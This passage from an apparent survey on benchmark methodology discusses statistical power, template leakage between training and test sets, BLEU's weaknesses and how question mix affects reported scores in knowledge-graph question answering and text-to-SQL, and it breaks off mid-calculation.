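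In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the statistical power of published comparisons on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Its smallest test, WNLI, has 147 questions, and the best system at the time scored 94.5%, which is about eight mistakes. They estimated that a new system would have to score 5.3 points higher to have an 80% chance of its improvement being detected, which means correcting nearly all eight mistakes. Papers that claimed improvements on WNLI reported an average gain of 1.7 points, or two to three questions. Across all the comparisons they collected, including those on much larger tests, they predicted adequate power for only 46%.

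Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose one system is truly 3 points better than another, but the measured gap must be at least 8 points to be significant. Every significant result will then overstate the size of the gap by a factor of more than two, and a few will favour the worse system. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the literature will contain too many large gains.

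Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

The first bracket reflects a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the systems' expected scores, σ² is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between repeated answers, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. Detecting the same difference between two query-writing systems that disagree on 20% of questions would take about 1,740. In another of Miller's examples, asking each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

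Finding no significant difference between two systems is not evidence that they are equally good. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model's accuracy is within 2 points of the original's. It takes 2,164 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 749 on the harder GPQA, where compression changed fewer answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. If compression changed answers at the same rate as on MMLU, a 150-question test set like QALD-9's could therefore show only that the two accuracies were within about 7.6 points of each other. A paper that reports "no significant drop" on QALD-9 may have missed a drop of several points.

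Even a large test can fail to separate systems with similar scores, especially when a leaderboard ranks many of them. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Without the correction, 36 comparisons between equally good systems at a 5% threshold would produce almost two false positives on average. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which would probably have distinguished more of the models.

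### When questions resemble one another

All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent. But questions from one template are often hard for the same reasons, so a system that gets one right tends to get the others right too.

Let each template supply m questions, and let r be the correlation between the scores of two questions from the same template. In the variance of a template's total score, each of the m questions contributes p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes rp(1 − p). The total is mp(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r). Survey statisticians call the last factor the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

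effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If r is 0, nothing changes. If r is 1, each template counts as a single question.

If a test has 1,000 questions from 38 equally large templates, m is about 26. If r is 0.2, the design effect is about 6, and the test carries as much information as about 165 independent questions. Its margin at 50% accuracy is then ±7.6 points, almost as wide as QALD-9's, instead of the ±3.1 points for 1,000 independent questions. Adding questions from the same templates would hardly help, because even an unlimited number could not raise the effective number above 38/0.2 = 190.

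The 0.2 is an assumption for illustration, and measured values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, where each template produces versions of one school mathematics problem with different names and numbers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.037. The same 1,000 questions would be worth about 51 independent ones with a correlation of 0.74, and about 516 with a correlation of 0.037. LC-QuAD 1.0's templates have blanks for relations as well as entities, so they produce more varied questions than GSM-Symbolic's, and their correlation is probably lower than 0.74. The correlation also depends on the system being tested, and Qiu's mathematics figure comes from a single small model.

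Qiu also measured the effect directly by drawing many tests of 100 mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% confidence interval was equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which correct for this by adding the correlations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, an Anthropic model's clustered standard errors were 3.05 times as large as its ordinary ones, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. The method needs many groups, because a few give too little information about how much groups differ. When there are only a few, Qiu suggests estimating r from earlier results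 or a pilot study.

GrailQA is also less precise than its size suggests, because it has about 13 questions per logical form. If that average also holds for the test set and r is again 0.2, its 13,231 questions give about as much precision as 3,900 independent ones, and two independent systems must differ by 2.2 points instead of 1.2 to be told apart. Clustering by domain matters even more in the zero-shot half, where roughly 6,600 questions come from only ten held-out domains, some of which may be easier than others. Even with a correlation as low as the 0.037 that Qiu found for code repositories, these questions would be equivalent to about 260 independent ones, with a margin of ±6 points. That margin applies to claims about new domains in general, not to claims about those ten alone. Comparisons of two systems may also lose less precision, since the same domains will often be easy for both.

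### What small tests do well

The design effect is also an argument for small tests. Since no two QALD questions share a logical form, QALD-9's 150 test questions may provide about as much information as the 1,000 template questions in the example above. A team can also check 150 hand-written questions and their answers far more easily than 13,000. This checking matters because a larger test reduces only random error. If a certain kind of question has wrong reference answers, adding more of the same kind makes the score more precise but no more accurate. Bowyer and colleagues observe that specialised tests are often small because good labels are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million.

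Large differences show up even on small tests. Gu and colleagues found a gap of 26 points in F1 between BERT and GloVe on zero-shot questions. QALD-9 has only 51 such questions, but at those scores a gap of about 13 points would have been detectable. The 17.5-point gap on compositional questions would just have passed the threshold for QALD-9's 53 compositional questions. The 2.3-point gap on i.i.d. questions is close to the smallest an unpaired comparison could detect even on GrailQA's 3,300.

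## What does generating questions from templates do to a test?

Shared templates make a test less precise than expected from its size, and they can also change what it measures. If training and test questions come from the same template, a system can score well by recognising the template and copying the names from the question into a query it learned in training.

### From one question to hundreds

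DBNQA, a benchmark of 894,499 questions over DBpedia, is the largest example. Its makers took questions from two smaller benchmarks, turned each into a template, and filled it with other entities. Linjordet and Balog (2020) follow one question through these stages in *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*. The queries below are slightly shortened.

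| Stage | Question | Query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | Is Peter Piper Pizza in the pizza industry? | `ASK { Peter_Piper_Pizza industry Pizza }` |
| Template | Is B in the A industry? | `SELECT ?a ?b { ?b industry ?a }` |
| Instance | Is robot comics in the publishing industry? | `ASK { Robot_Comics industry Publishing }` |
| Instance | Is tiger aircraft in the aerospace industry? | `ASK { Tiger_Aircraft industry Aerospace }` |

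An ASK query returns true or false. The template's SELECT query finds all the pairs in DBpedia that the relation "industry" connects, and these pairs fill the blanks A and B. Since every pair comes from an existing fact, the correct answer to every question from this template is "true". Experts reviewed the templates but not the finished questions, which can be clumsy, such as one about whether Justin Madden studied at the "australian catholic university university".

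Most of DBNQA's seeds come from LC-QuAD 1.0, whose questions were also generated from templates. LC-QuAD 1.0 started with 38 abstract query shapes made by hand, each reaching at most two steps from a starting entity, although the published file contains only 35. The shapes were filled with approved entities and relations, and each resulting query was turned into a stilted question. Crowd workers reworded the questions and experts reviewed the result, which gave 5,000 questions. LC-QuAD 2.0 has about 30,000 questions from 22 shapes, which were based on existing question sets. Crowd workers reworded each question, others paraphrased the new version, and a third group checked that the two versions meant the same.

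Linjordet (2022), in *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, reports that DBNQA has 5,217 templates, with an average of 171 questions each. At least 4,700 of these templates must come from LC-QuAD, because the other source, a QALD training set, has only 517 questions. LC-QuAD's 5,000 questions were themselves generated from 38 shapes, so most of DBNQA's several hundred thousand questions go back to those 38 shapes.

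Splitting template-generated questions at random almost guarantees that the test set contains templates seen in training. Suppose a template has m questions, each with an 80% chance of landing in the training set. The probability that a given test question shares its template with no training question is about 0.2^(m−1), which is 0.16% for a template with five questions.

### Counting patterns instead of questions

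The number of questions in a benchmark is a poor measure of their variety. SimpleQuestions has 108,442 questions but only 2,004 logical forms. These forms apparently differ only in the relation, because Gu and colleagues also count 2,004 relations, and every query uses one relation and no function. If the relation were ignored as well as the entity, all the questions would share a single pattern.

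The same problem arises in text-to-SQL, which means translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases made of tables. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) measured variety at two levels. They first replaced entities and values with variables and counted the distinct queries that remained. Then they also removed the names of tables and columns and counted the distinct patterns. "Which rivers run through Florida?" and "Which cities are in Alabama?" have different queries, but both can follow the pattern of selecting one column from a table where another column has a given value.

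| Dataset | Questions | Distinct queries | Patterns | Share of questions with the commonest pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiSQL (Wikipedia tables) | 80,654 | 77,840 | 488 | 53% |
| ATIS (flight booking) | 5,280 | 947 | 751 | 16% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 877 | 246 | 98 | 37% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 128 | 110 | 89 | 9% |

WikiSQL looks extremely varied if we count distinct queries, with almost one per question, because its questions are about thousands of different tables. But it has fewer query patterns than ATIS, which is one fifteenth of its size. The most common pattern covers 53% of WikiSQL questions, so there is a 28% chance that two randomly chosen questions both have it. The equivalent chance for ATIS is under 3%.

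WikiSQL's queries are also simpler. Its makers generated them automatically and had crowd workers rephrase the resulting questions. None of the queries combines two tables or contains another query. ATIS, whose questions came from people trying to book flights, has queries with up to eight SELECT statements. *LLMSQL* (2025) reports that several small fine-tuned models, one with only a billion parameters, exceed 90% accuracy on a revised version of WikiSQL.

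Questions written by users can also repeat the same queries. Restaurants, a set of users' questions about places to eat, has 378 questions but only 23 distinct queries. People ask the same things in different words, so a random split of their questions will also put the same query in both the training and test sets.

### What happens when the test templates are new?

Linjordet and Balog tested how much DBNQA scores depend on familiar templates. They first split the questions at random in five different ways, always with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. For their second split, they divided the templates first and placed each question with its template. DBNQA does not record which template produced a question, so they inferred it from the fixed words in the question and the relations in its query. They reserved for testing the templates that came from the test questions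 in LC-QuAD's official split, which gave 148,397 test questions.

They trained three versions of a small neural network that translates a question into a query one symbol at a time. Two of them have attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant words of the question at each step. The researchers scored the queries by BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference query on which higher is better, and by perplexity, on which lower is better. If p_i is the probability that the network gives to the i-th of N symbols in the reference query, then

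perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

| Network | BLEU, random split | BLEU, new templates | Perplexity, random split | Perplexity, new templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attention | 62.5 | 41.1 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Global attention | 79.2 | 54.4 | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| Local attention | 80.5 | 54.6 | 1.5 | 9.0 |

The best network lost 26 points of BLEU. Its perplexity rose from 1.5 to 9.0, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next symbol fell from about 65% to 11%. Each network's BLEU scores had a standard deviation of less than two points across the five random splits, so chance in how the questions were divided cannot explain the drop.

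The second split also allows a cleaner comparison, because its validation questions came from the training templates and its test questions came from new ones. The network with local attention scored 84.7 on validation and 54.6 on the test. Training quality cannot explain this gap, because both scores come from the same trained network.

Linjordet and Balog next varied the amount of training data from an eighth of the training set to all of it. The two networks with attention improved steadily, even on new templates. This is evidence of some generalisation, but possibly not of learning to build new queries. Even an eighth of the training set has about 20 questions per template on average, so the larger sets mainly added entities. A network that writes whole names as single symbols can't produce a name it has never seen, so part of the improvement may come from a larger vocabulary.

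In a third experiment, they moved half of the reserved templates into the training set. Perplexity on the remaining test questions improved for all three networks, from 9.0 to 6.6 for the network with local attention. BLEU rose by 2.4 points for that network and by 1.5 for the network without attention, but fell by 1.3 for the third. Moving the templates also changed the test set, and they trained each network only once, so this is weak evidence that more templates help.

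### What BLEU misses

A score of 54.6 sounds as if the networks got about half of the queries right. BLEU does not measure that. Developed for translation between human languages, it compares short runs of symbols:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of single symbols in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and so on. BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. The result is usually multiplied by 100.

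If a system writes "founder" instead of "industry" in the Robot Comics query, `ASK WHERE { Robot_Comics industry Publishing }`, it still gets six of the seven symbols right, along with four of the six adjacent pairs, two of the five triples and one of the four runs of four. Its BLEU score is 49, although it has written a query for something else. In a longer query, one wrong relation would lower the score even less. A correct query can also lose points for listing its conditions in a different order, even though the order doesn't affect the answer.

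Linjordet later retrained the three networks on the split with new templates, along with two larger architectures, the convolutional network ConvS2S and the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. Linjordet also counted exact matches.

| Network | BLEU | Queries identical to the reference | Answers identical to the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attention | 43.2 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
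| Global attention | 54.8 | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| Local attention | 55.8 | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| ConvS2S | 58.2 | 8.5% | 12.6% |
| Transformer | 57.0 | 11.3% | 22.9% |

The network without attention scored 43 on BLEU but wrote almost no correct queries. ConvS2S had the highest BLEU score, but the Transformer, which came second, got nearly twice as many answers right. Comparing answers is a more lenient test than comparing queries, because a wrong query can return the right answer. For the question about Justin Madden's university, one network's query checked only whether he had attended any university, and it returned "true", as the correct query did.

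*Neural Machine Translating from Natural Language to SPARQL* (2019) reports that ConvS2S wrote 85% of the test queries correctly on a random split of DBNQA. Linjordet's version got 8.5% right on new templates. The two implementations differ, so the split may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is far larger than BLEU scores suggest. The 2019 paper also reports that ConvS2S got only 8% right when trained on LC-QuAD's original 5,000 questions. Expanding these questions into hundreds of thousands made the network much better at questions from the same templates but, as far as these two experiments can be compared, hardly better at others.

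Even the 8.5% does not show that ConvS2S could combine relations in new ways. Linjordet and Balog define a template as a wording together with a query, so the query pattern of a new template can appear in the training set under another wording. Jiang and Usbeck found that, in the same official split of LC-QuAD, 43% of test questions had a set of schema items that also occurred in a training question. Some of the new templates in DBNQA are therefore only new ways of phrasing a familiar query.

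### A baseline that cannot write a new query

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues examined the same problem in text-to-SQL with a stricter division. The usual question split prevents an identical pair of question and query from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the same query can still appear in both if the question's wording or an entity differs. Their query split prevents this by replacing the entities in each query with variables, grouping the queries that become identical, and assigning each group, with all its questions, to one set.

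In an example from Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, a system that has learned to list a professor's courses and to list the courses held on Fridays should also be able to list that professor's Friday courses. A query split can test this ability, but a question split may never do so.

One system was built to test how well a system could score by repetition alone, so it can only reuse query templates from its training set. For a new question, a neural network chooses one of these templates and labels the words in the question that should fill its blanks, such as the name of a city. The system cannot produce a query from any other template, so by design it scores zero on every query split.

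The table gives its accuracy on question splits, then the accuracy of three systems on both splits. The first is a network that can copy words from the question into the query, and the other two come from earlier papers, one by Dong and Lapata and one by Iyer and colleagues. All figures are percentages of queries that match the reference.

| Dataset | Template baseline, question split | Copying network, question / query split | Dong and Lapata, question / query split | Iyer and colleagues, question / query split |
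| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising | 80 | 70 / 0 | 46 / 2 | 41 / 1 |
| ATIS | 46 | 51 / 32 | 46 / 23 | 45 / 17 |
| GeoQuery | 57 | 71 / 20 | 62 / 31 | 66 / 40 |
| Restaurants | 95 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 11 | 100 / 8 |
| Scholar | 52 | 59 / 5 | 44 / 6 | 44 / 3 |
| Academic | 0 | 81 / 74 | 63 / 54 | 76 / 70 |
| IMDB | 0 | 26 / 9 | 6 / 2 | 10 / 4 |
| Yelp | 1 | 12 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 6 |

On Advising, a set of students' questions about university courses, the template baseline scored 80%, beating all three systems. A system can therefore score highly on that question split without being able to write a new query. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also calculated that a baseline that always chose the right template and filled it correctly would score 100% on Advising and Restaurants, 84% on Scholar, 78% on GeoQuery and 69% on ATIS. These figures are the share of each test set that a system could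 answer with queries from the training set.

The copying network's errors are consistent with this. On Advising's query split, 675 of its 705 outputs matched another query in the dataset except for the names. On ATIS, only 68 of 347 outputs were such copies, while 111 were correct and 162 were new but wrong. The ranking of benchmarks by difficulty can reverse with the split. For this network, ATIS was the hardest of the first five datasets on the question split and the easiest on the query split.

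Academic, IMDB and Yelp have almost one distinct query per question, so the two splits of each dataset are much alike. The copying network got only 9% on IMDB's query split and 4% on Yelp's. It got 74% on Academic's, where every question begins with "return me" and adds conditions in a regular way.

What counts as a new query also depends on the query language. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query in GeoQuery, but different logical forms in an older notation that stays closer to the wording, so a split by logical form can put one question in the training set and the other in the test set. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison with this notation on ATIS and GeoQuery, the choice of split had little effect.

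### Templates and wording

Templates also make the wording of questions predictable, and splitting the data by query doesn't prevent this. *FRASE* trained five language models on the template wording of LC-QuAD 2.0, then tested them on both the template questions and versions that people had reworded, which called for the same queries. Phi-4, the best of the five, scored 37% accuracy and 86 BLEU on the template questions, but only 21% and 42 on the reworded ones.

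Template-generated questions can still sound unnatural after crowd workers reword them. Linjordet took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, DBNQA, LC-QuAD 2.0 and GrailQA, and asked new crowd workers to rate and improve them. The workers replaced most of the questions, and the trained systems did worse on the new versions. Scores on the original wording therefore overstated how well the systems handle questions that people find natural. The systems may still have learned something useful, since any change away from the training data tends to lower scores.

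### When is it reasonable to share templates?

Templates have several advantages, including a low cost per question. An expert who writes one correct query for a template has labelled every question generated from it, though a mistake in the query also affects them all. Benchmark makers can also choose how many questions of each kind to include, which is difficult with questions collected from users.

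*EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) makes the best case for sharing templates between training and test sets. The researchers asked 222 staff at a Korean university hospital what they look up in patient records, and received 1,742 questions and requests. After merging duplicates and adding simple variants, they had 174 templates for questions the database can answer and 56 for questions it can't. Four graduate students spent five months writing and revising the SQL queries for two hospital databases. Combining the templates with time expressions, paraphrases and values from the records produced about 24,000 questions, including roughly 65 answerable questions for each hand-written query.

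Lee and colleagues deliberately put every template in the training, validation and test sets. If the 174 templates cover what hospital staff ask, a developer has no reason to withhold any of them from training, and the test measures the ability that matters, which is handling new wordings, dates and patients. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues accept the same argument for question splits if the dataset covers everything users might want to know.

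When training and test questions shared templates, T5-base, a small language model from 2020, correctly answered about 95% of the answerable test questions on both databases. A third of the test questions had no answer in the database, and refusing these was harder. Without a way to refuse, only 64% of the model's responses were right. A system trained on other databases, with no EHRSQL questions, got 5 of 107 right, and those were the few questions whose SQL it could express. Both the templates and the hospital databases were new to this system, so its result does not isolate the effect of the templates, but it does show that T5's 95% depended on the right kind of training data.

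The defence depends on how well the templates cover real questions, which EHRSQL does not measure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their poll covered one hospital, and they discarded ambiguous requests or reclassified them as unanswerable. A second poll at another hospital would test coverage by showing what share of the new answerable questions fits one of the 174 templates.

*Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) gives some reason to expect that a small set of templates can cover most queries. In its collection of SQL queries, the most frequent 13% of templates account for 90% of the queries, and a few hundred cover the vast majority. But some of the databases came from text-to-SQL benchmarks, which may be more uniform than those that companies and hospitals use. The remaining 10% of queries are spread over the other 87% of templates. These queries tend to be more complex, and a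 test with only common templates would show almost nothing about how well a system handles them.

### Recent tests with new templates

Newer systems do much better on new templates than systems from 2018 did. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) tested five newer systems on a corrected version of Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark with many databases. They divided it by template, by query length and by database, and added EHRSQL for comparison. The scores are the percentage of queries that return the right result.

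| System | New templates | Longer queries | New databases | EHRSQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-large | 69.0 | 24.3 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| T5-3B | 73.8 | 28.2 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, partly fine-tuned | 67.3 | 29.6 | 71.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fully fine-tuned | 69.7 | 36.1 | 73.1 | 64.0 |
| DAIL-SQL, based on GPT | 86.0 | 66.4 | 76.5 | 54.2 |

Every system did far worse on longer queries than on new templates. The comparison has no random split, so it doesn't show how much new templates alone lower scores. DAIL-SQL, the only system that was not fine-tuned, gives a general language model a few similar examples with each question. It came first on all three splits of Spider and last on EHRSQL, the one test where training and test questions share all their templates. EHRSQL differs in other ways, including its unanswerable questions, but one would expect this reversal if fine-tuning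 on shared templates gives a system an advantage that it loses elsewhere.

*FRASE* reports a more puzzling result. It counts 30 templates in LC-QuAD 2.0, not 22, and reserves six for testing. BLEU was substantially lower than on the original split, but answer accuracy was slightly higher. The reserved templates are not only new but also have longer queries, averaging 36 words against 16 in the training set. The 3,024 test questions all come from these six templates. If the correlation within templates were 0.2, they would give about as much information as 30 independent questions. A different choice of six templates could also have changed the result.

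Average scores can also hide a sharp divide between queries a system can build by recombining what it learned and queries it can't produce. *GLARE* (2026), which describes an interface for querying explanations of a model's behaviour, tested a text-to-SQL model trained on templates. The model scored 100% on two kinds of new query that chained familiar filters or matched text in a familiar way. It scored 0% on five kinds that needed SQL constructs absent from training, such as ranking rows within groups. All its queries still ran, because it fell back on the closest template from its training. *GLARE* calls this graceful degradation, but it may be worse for a user than an error message, since the system returns a plausible answer to a different question.

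All these splits class a template as either new or familiar, although a new one may share most of its parts with a training template. *Know Your Context Bank* (Li, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much two queries overlap. It breaks each query into decisions, such as what to count, which rows to keep and which tables to join, and calculates the proportion they have in common. Two questions that count schools with the same grade range, one in Amador and one in Alameda, share four of five decisions, so their overlap is 0.8.

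The Google researchers then generated 1,097 test questions at chosen distances from a collection of 1,501 example queries. They selected the questions so that a system without the examples would be about equally accurate at every distance. The *FRASE* split lacks this control. Retrieving examples for the prompt and fine-tuning on them both helped most on the closest questions. The benefit shrank step by step with distance and had largely disappeared once about three quarters of a question's decisions were new. Fine-tuning until the model could reproduce the examples sometimes lowered accuracy on databases outside the collection.

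## How much does the mix of questions change a reported score or gain?

Most systems are much better at some kinds of question than at others, so an overall score depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. If a share w_k of the test questions belongs to type k, and the system's accuracy on that type is a_k, its overall score is

S = Σ w_k a_k.

The overall score is exactly the average of the scores on each question type, weighted by each type's share of the questions, w_k. This holds for exact match and for average F1, provided that every question belongs to exactly one type. If a change to the system raises its score on each type k by Δa_k, the overall score rises by Σ w_k Δa_k. The shares depend on the benchmark, while the per-type gains depend mostly on the system, so the same improvement can produce very different overall gains on two benchmarks.

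The identity is also a way to check published figures. Gu and colleagues report scores for seven systems on GrailQA, overall and at each level. Their stated mix of 25% i.i.d., 25% compositional and 50% zero-shot questions gives slightly wrong overall scores, for example 19.1 for a system with a published F1 of 18.4. Shares of 24%, 23% and 53% reproduce all seven overall scores to within 0.2 points, so the test set probably has about that mix.

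### The same improvement on different benchmarks

Gu and colleagues built two systems, Transduction and Ranking. Transduction writes a query one symbol at a time. Ranking lists the possible queries within two steps of each entity in the question, scores them all and returns the best. Each system has one version with BERT and one with the older GloVe word vectors.

Replacing GloVe with BERT in Transduction helps far more on compositional and zero-shot questions than on i.i.d. ones, mainly because BERT helps the system match words to relations that were not in the training data. For a question about the Oakland Raiders' home games, the BERT version found the unfamiliar relation "home team", while the GloVe version chose a relation from the training data for a team's stadium.

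Transduction also benefits from vocabulary pruning, which lets the model use only schema items within two steps of an entity in the question. The gains from pruning follow the opposite pattern and are largest on i.i.d. questions.

The table combines the gains at each level with the shares that Jiang and Usbeck counted in three other benchmarks. The forecasts in the last four columns are simple arithmetic and appear in neither paper. The forecasts for GrailQA use the stated 25/25/50 mix.

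| Change | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | GrailQA | QALD-9 | LC-QuAD 1.0 | LC-QuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT in Transduction (F1) | +2.3 | +17.5 | +26.2 | +18.1 | +15.8 | +11.0 | +6.6 |
| Pruning in Transduction (F1) | +11.2 | +6.0 | +5.9 | +7.3 | +7.6 | +8.3 | +10.0 |
| BERT in Ranking (exact match) | −2.3 | +5.5 | +19.7 | +10.7 | +7.9 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

On a benchmark with only i.i.d. questions, BERT would add 2.3 points to Transduction (the i.i.d. column), about an eighth of its gain on GrailQA.

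A test with many i.i.d. questions shrinks some gains but not others, so it can change which of two ideas looks better. On GrailQA, BERT improves Transduction's score more than twice as much as pruning does. With LC-QuAD 2.0's mix of questions, pruning would improve it more than BERT would.

The forecasts assume that the gain at each level carries over from GrailQA, but it may not. GrailQA holds out whole domains, whereas a question in LC-QuAD 2.0 can be zero-shot because a single relation is missing from the training data, and BERT may help less with such questions. The benchmarks also use different knowledge bases.

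The forecast also depends on how the questions are labelled. The QALD-9 questions that Jiang and Usbeck's program labels i.i.d. are probably compositional by the original definition. Counting them as compositional raises the forecast for BERT in Transduction from 15.8 to 20.5 points, which is more than on GrailQA. The order of GrailQA and QALD-9 is therefore uncertain, but the large difference between GrailQA and LC-QuAD 2.0 would remain even if the labels were moderately wrong.

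### When the ranking reverses

In the Ranking system, GloVe scores higher than BERT on i.i.d. questions, with an exact match of 62.2 against 59.9, but lower overall, with 39.5 against 50.6, because BERT is far ahead on zero-shot questions. A benchmark with a random split could have led researchers to keep using GloVe, the older technique.

GloVe's 2.3-point lead on i.i.d. questions is weak evidence that it works better than BERT on them, because the lead is barely large enough to detect and shrinks to 0.3 points in F1. It would be safer to conclude that BERT makes little difference to this system on i.i.d. questions.

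If the measured differences are taken at face value, the order of the two versions changes as the share of i.i.d. questions, x, grows. If the rest are compositional, the versions tie when 2.3x = 5.5(1 − x), which gives x = 71%. If the rest are zero-shot, the versions tie at 90%. LC-QuAD 2.0 is close to a tie, with 77% i.i.d. questions and a mixture of the other two levels.

A clearer reversal involves QGG, an existing system that Gu and colleagues adapted to GrailQA. It learns to build queries by training on question-answer pairs, without being given the correct queries.

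| System | Overall F1 | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transduction with BERT | 36.8 | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| QGG | 36.7 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 36.6 |

Transduction and QGG tie on overall score, but Transduction is 13 points better on i.i.d. questions and QGG is 7 points better on zero-shot ones. With LC-QuAD 2.0's mix of questions, Transduction would lead by 49 to 39.

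Zero-shot questions raise the overall scores of recent systems that do best on them. *PPoGA* (2026) describes a system that prompts GPT-3.5 to plan its steps through the knowledge base, and reports scores of 78.9 on GrailQA overall and 82.3 on the zero-shot questions. Without those questions, the system's overall score would fall to around 75, while the scores of Gu and colleagues' Transduction and Ranking systems would rise.

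### Reasoning paths

Each level's accuracy is also a weighted average over questions that differ in length, wording and topic. A benchmark can have sensible shares of i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot questions but very few long questions at any level.

Dutt, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *Designing harder benchmarks for evaluating zero-shot generalizability in Question Answering*, found this problem in GrailQA. They sorted its questions by reasoning path. For example, the path for "Which white tea grows in Fujian?" starts from two entities, white tea and Fujian, each one step from the answer. The path does not record which relations or entities are involved, so questions about tea, rockets and radio stations can all have the same path.

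Among the zero-shot questions in GrailQA's development set, 78.5% start from one entity and reach the answer in one step, while only about 0.5% start from one entity and need three. Dutt and colleagues attribute this imbalance to GrailQA's method of generating queries by walking through the Freebase schema, which finds short paths more easily than long ones.

GrailQA++ is a new test built by choosing the path first. For each of seven paths, matching queries were sampled from Freebase and kept only if they contained at least one relation or class absent from GrailQA's training set. Three annotators with experience in the field then wrote the questions. In a pilot with 35 queries, all three agreed on 75% of the questions and at least two agreed on 97%. The finished test has 1,000 questions, all zero-shot, with 10% to 17% on each path.

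They tested four systems trained on GrailQA. RNG-KBQA lists and ranks candidate queries, then uses a language model to write the final query. ArcaneQA builds a query piece by piece, checking at each stage which continuations the knowledge base allows. BERT-Ranker and BERT-Transducer are Gu and colleagues' Ranking and Transduction systems. All four did much worse on the new test. Compared with GrailQA's zero-shot questions, exact match fell from 90.1 to 53.6 for RNG-KBQA and from 43.8 to 10.3 for BERT-Transducer.

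The table gives the shares of each path and the exact match of the three systems with published results by path.

| Path | Share of GrailQA | Share of GrailQA++ | RNG-KBQA on GrailQA | RNG-KBQA on GrailQA++ | ArcaneQA on GrailQA++ | BERT-Ranker on GrailQA++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One entity, one step | 78.5% | 10.4% | 93.1 | 90.4 | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| One entity, two steps | 16.6% | 17.2% | 81.9 | 75.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 |
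| Two entities, one step each | 3.2% | 14.9% | 98.1 | 97.3 | 53.7 | 0.0 |
| One entity, three steps | 0.5% | 14.6% | 0.0 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| Two entities, one and two steps | 0.2% | 13.1% | 0.0 | 73.3 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Two entities that meet one step before the answer | 0.9% | 16.0% | 22.2 | 38.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Another layout with several entities and at least three relations | 0.0% | 13.5% | none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

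Many of the zeros occur because BERT-Ranker only lists queries that start from one entity and take one or two steps, so it cannot write the correct query for any other path. Its highest possible exact match is 95% with GrailQA's mix of questions and 28% with GrailQA++'s. Most of its low score on GrailQA++ therefore follows from this limit.

RNG-KBQA's list leaves out three-step paths and the layout in the last row. The system wrote a two-step query for 65% of the three-step questions, and a query with one entity and one step for 76% of the questions in the last row. Dutt and colleagues observed more generally that systems did better on paths that were common in training. The training mix therefore affects the accuracies themselves, and a system trained on more long questions might do better on them.

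### How much of the fall comes from the mix?

GrailQA++ has different shares of each path from GrailQA, and its questions may also be harder or easier within each path. To separate these effects, let w and a be the shares and accuracies on GrailQA, and w′ and a′ those on GrailQA++. Then

S′ − S = Σ (w′_k − w_k) a′_k + Σ w_k (a′_k − a_k).

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of differences within each path. Demographers do much the same when they compare death rates in countries with young and old populations by applying the same age structure to both.

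For RNG-KBQA, GrailQA++'s accuracies weighted by GrailQA's shares give

0.785 × 90.4 + 0.166 × 75.6 + 0.032 × 97.3 + … ≈ 87.

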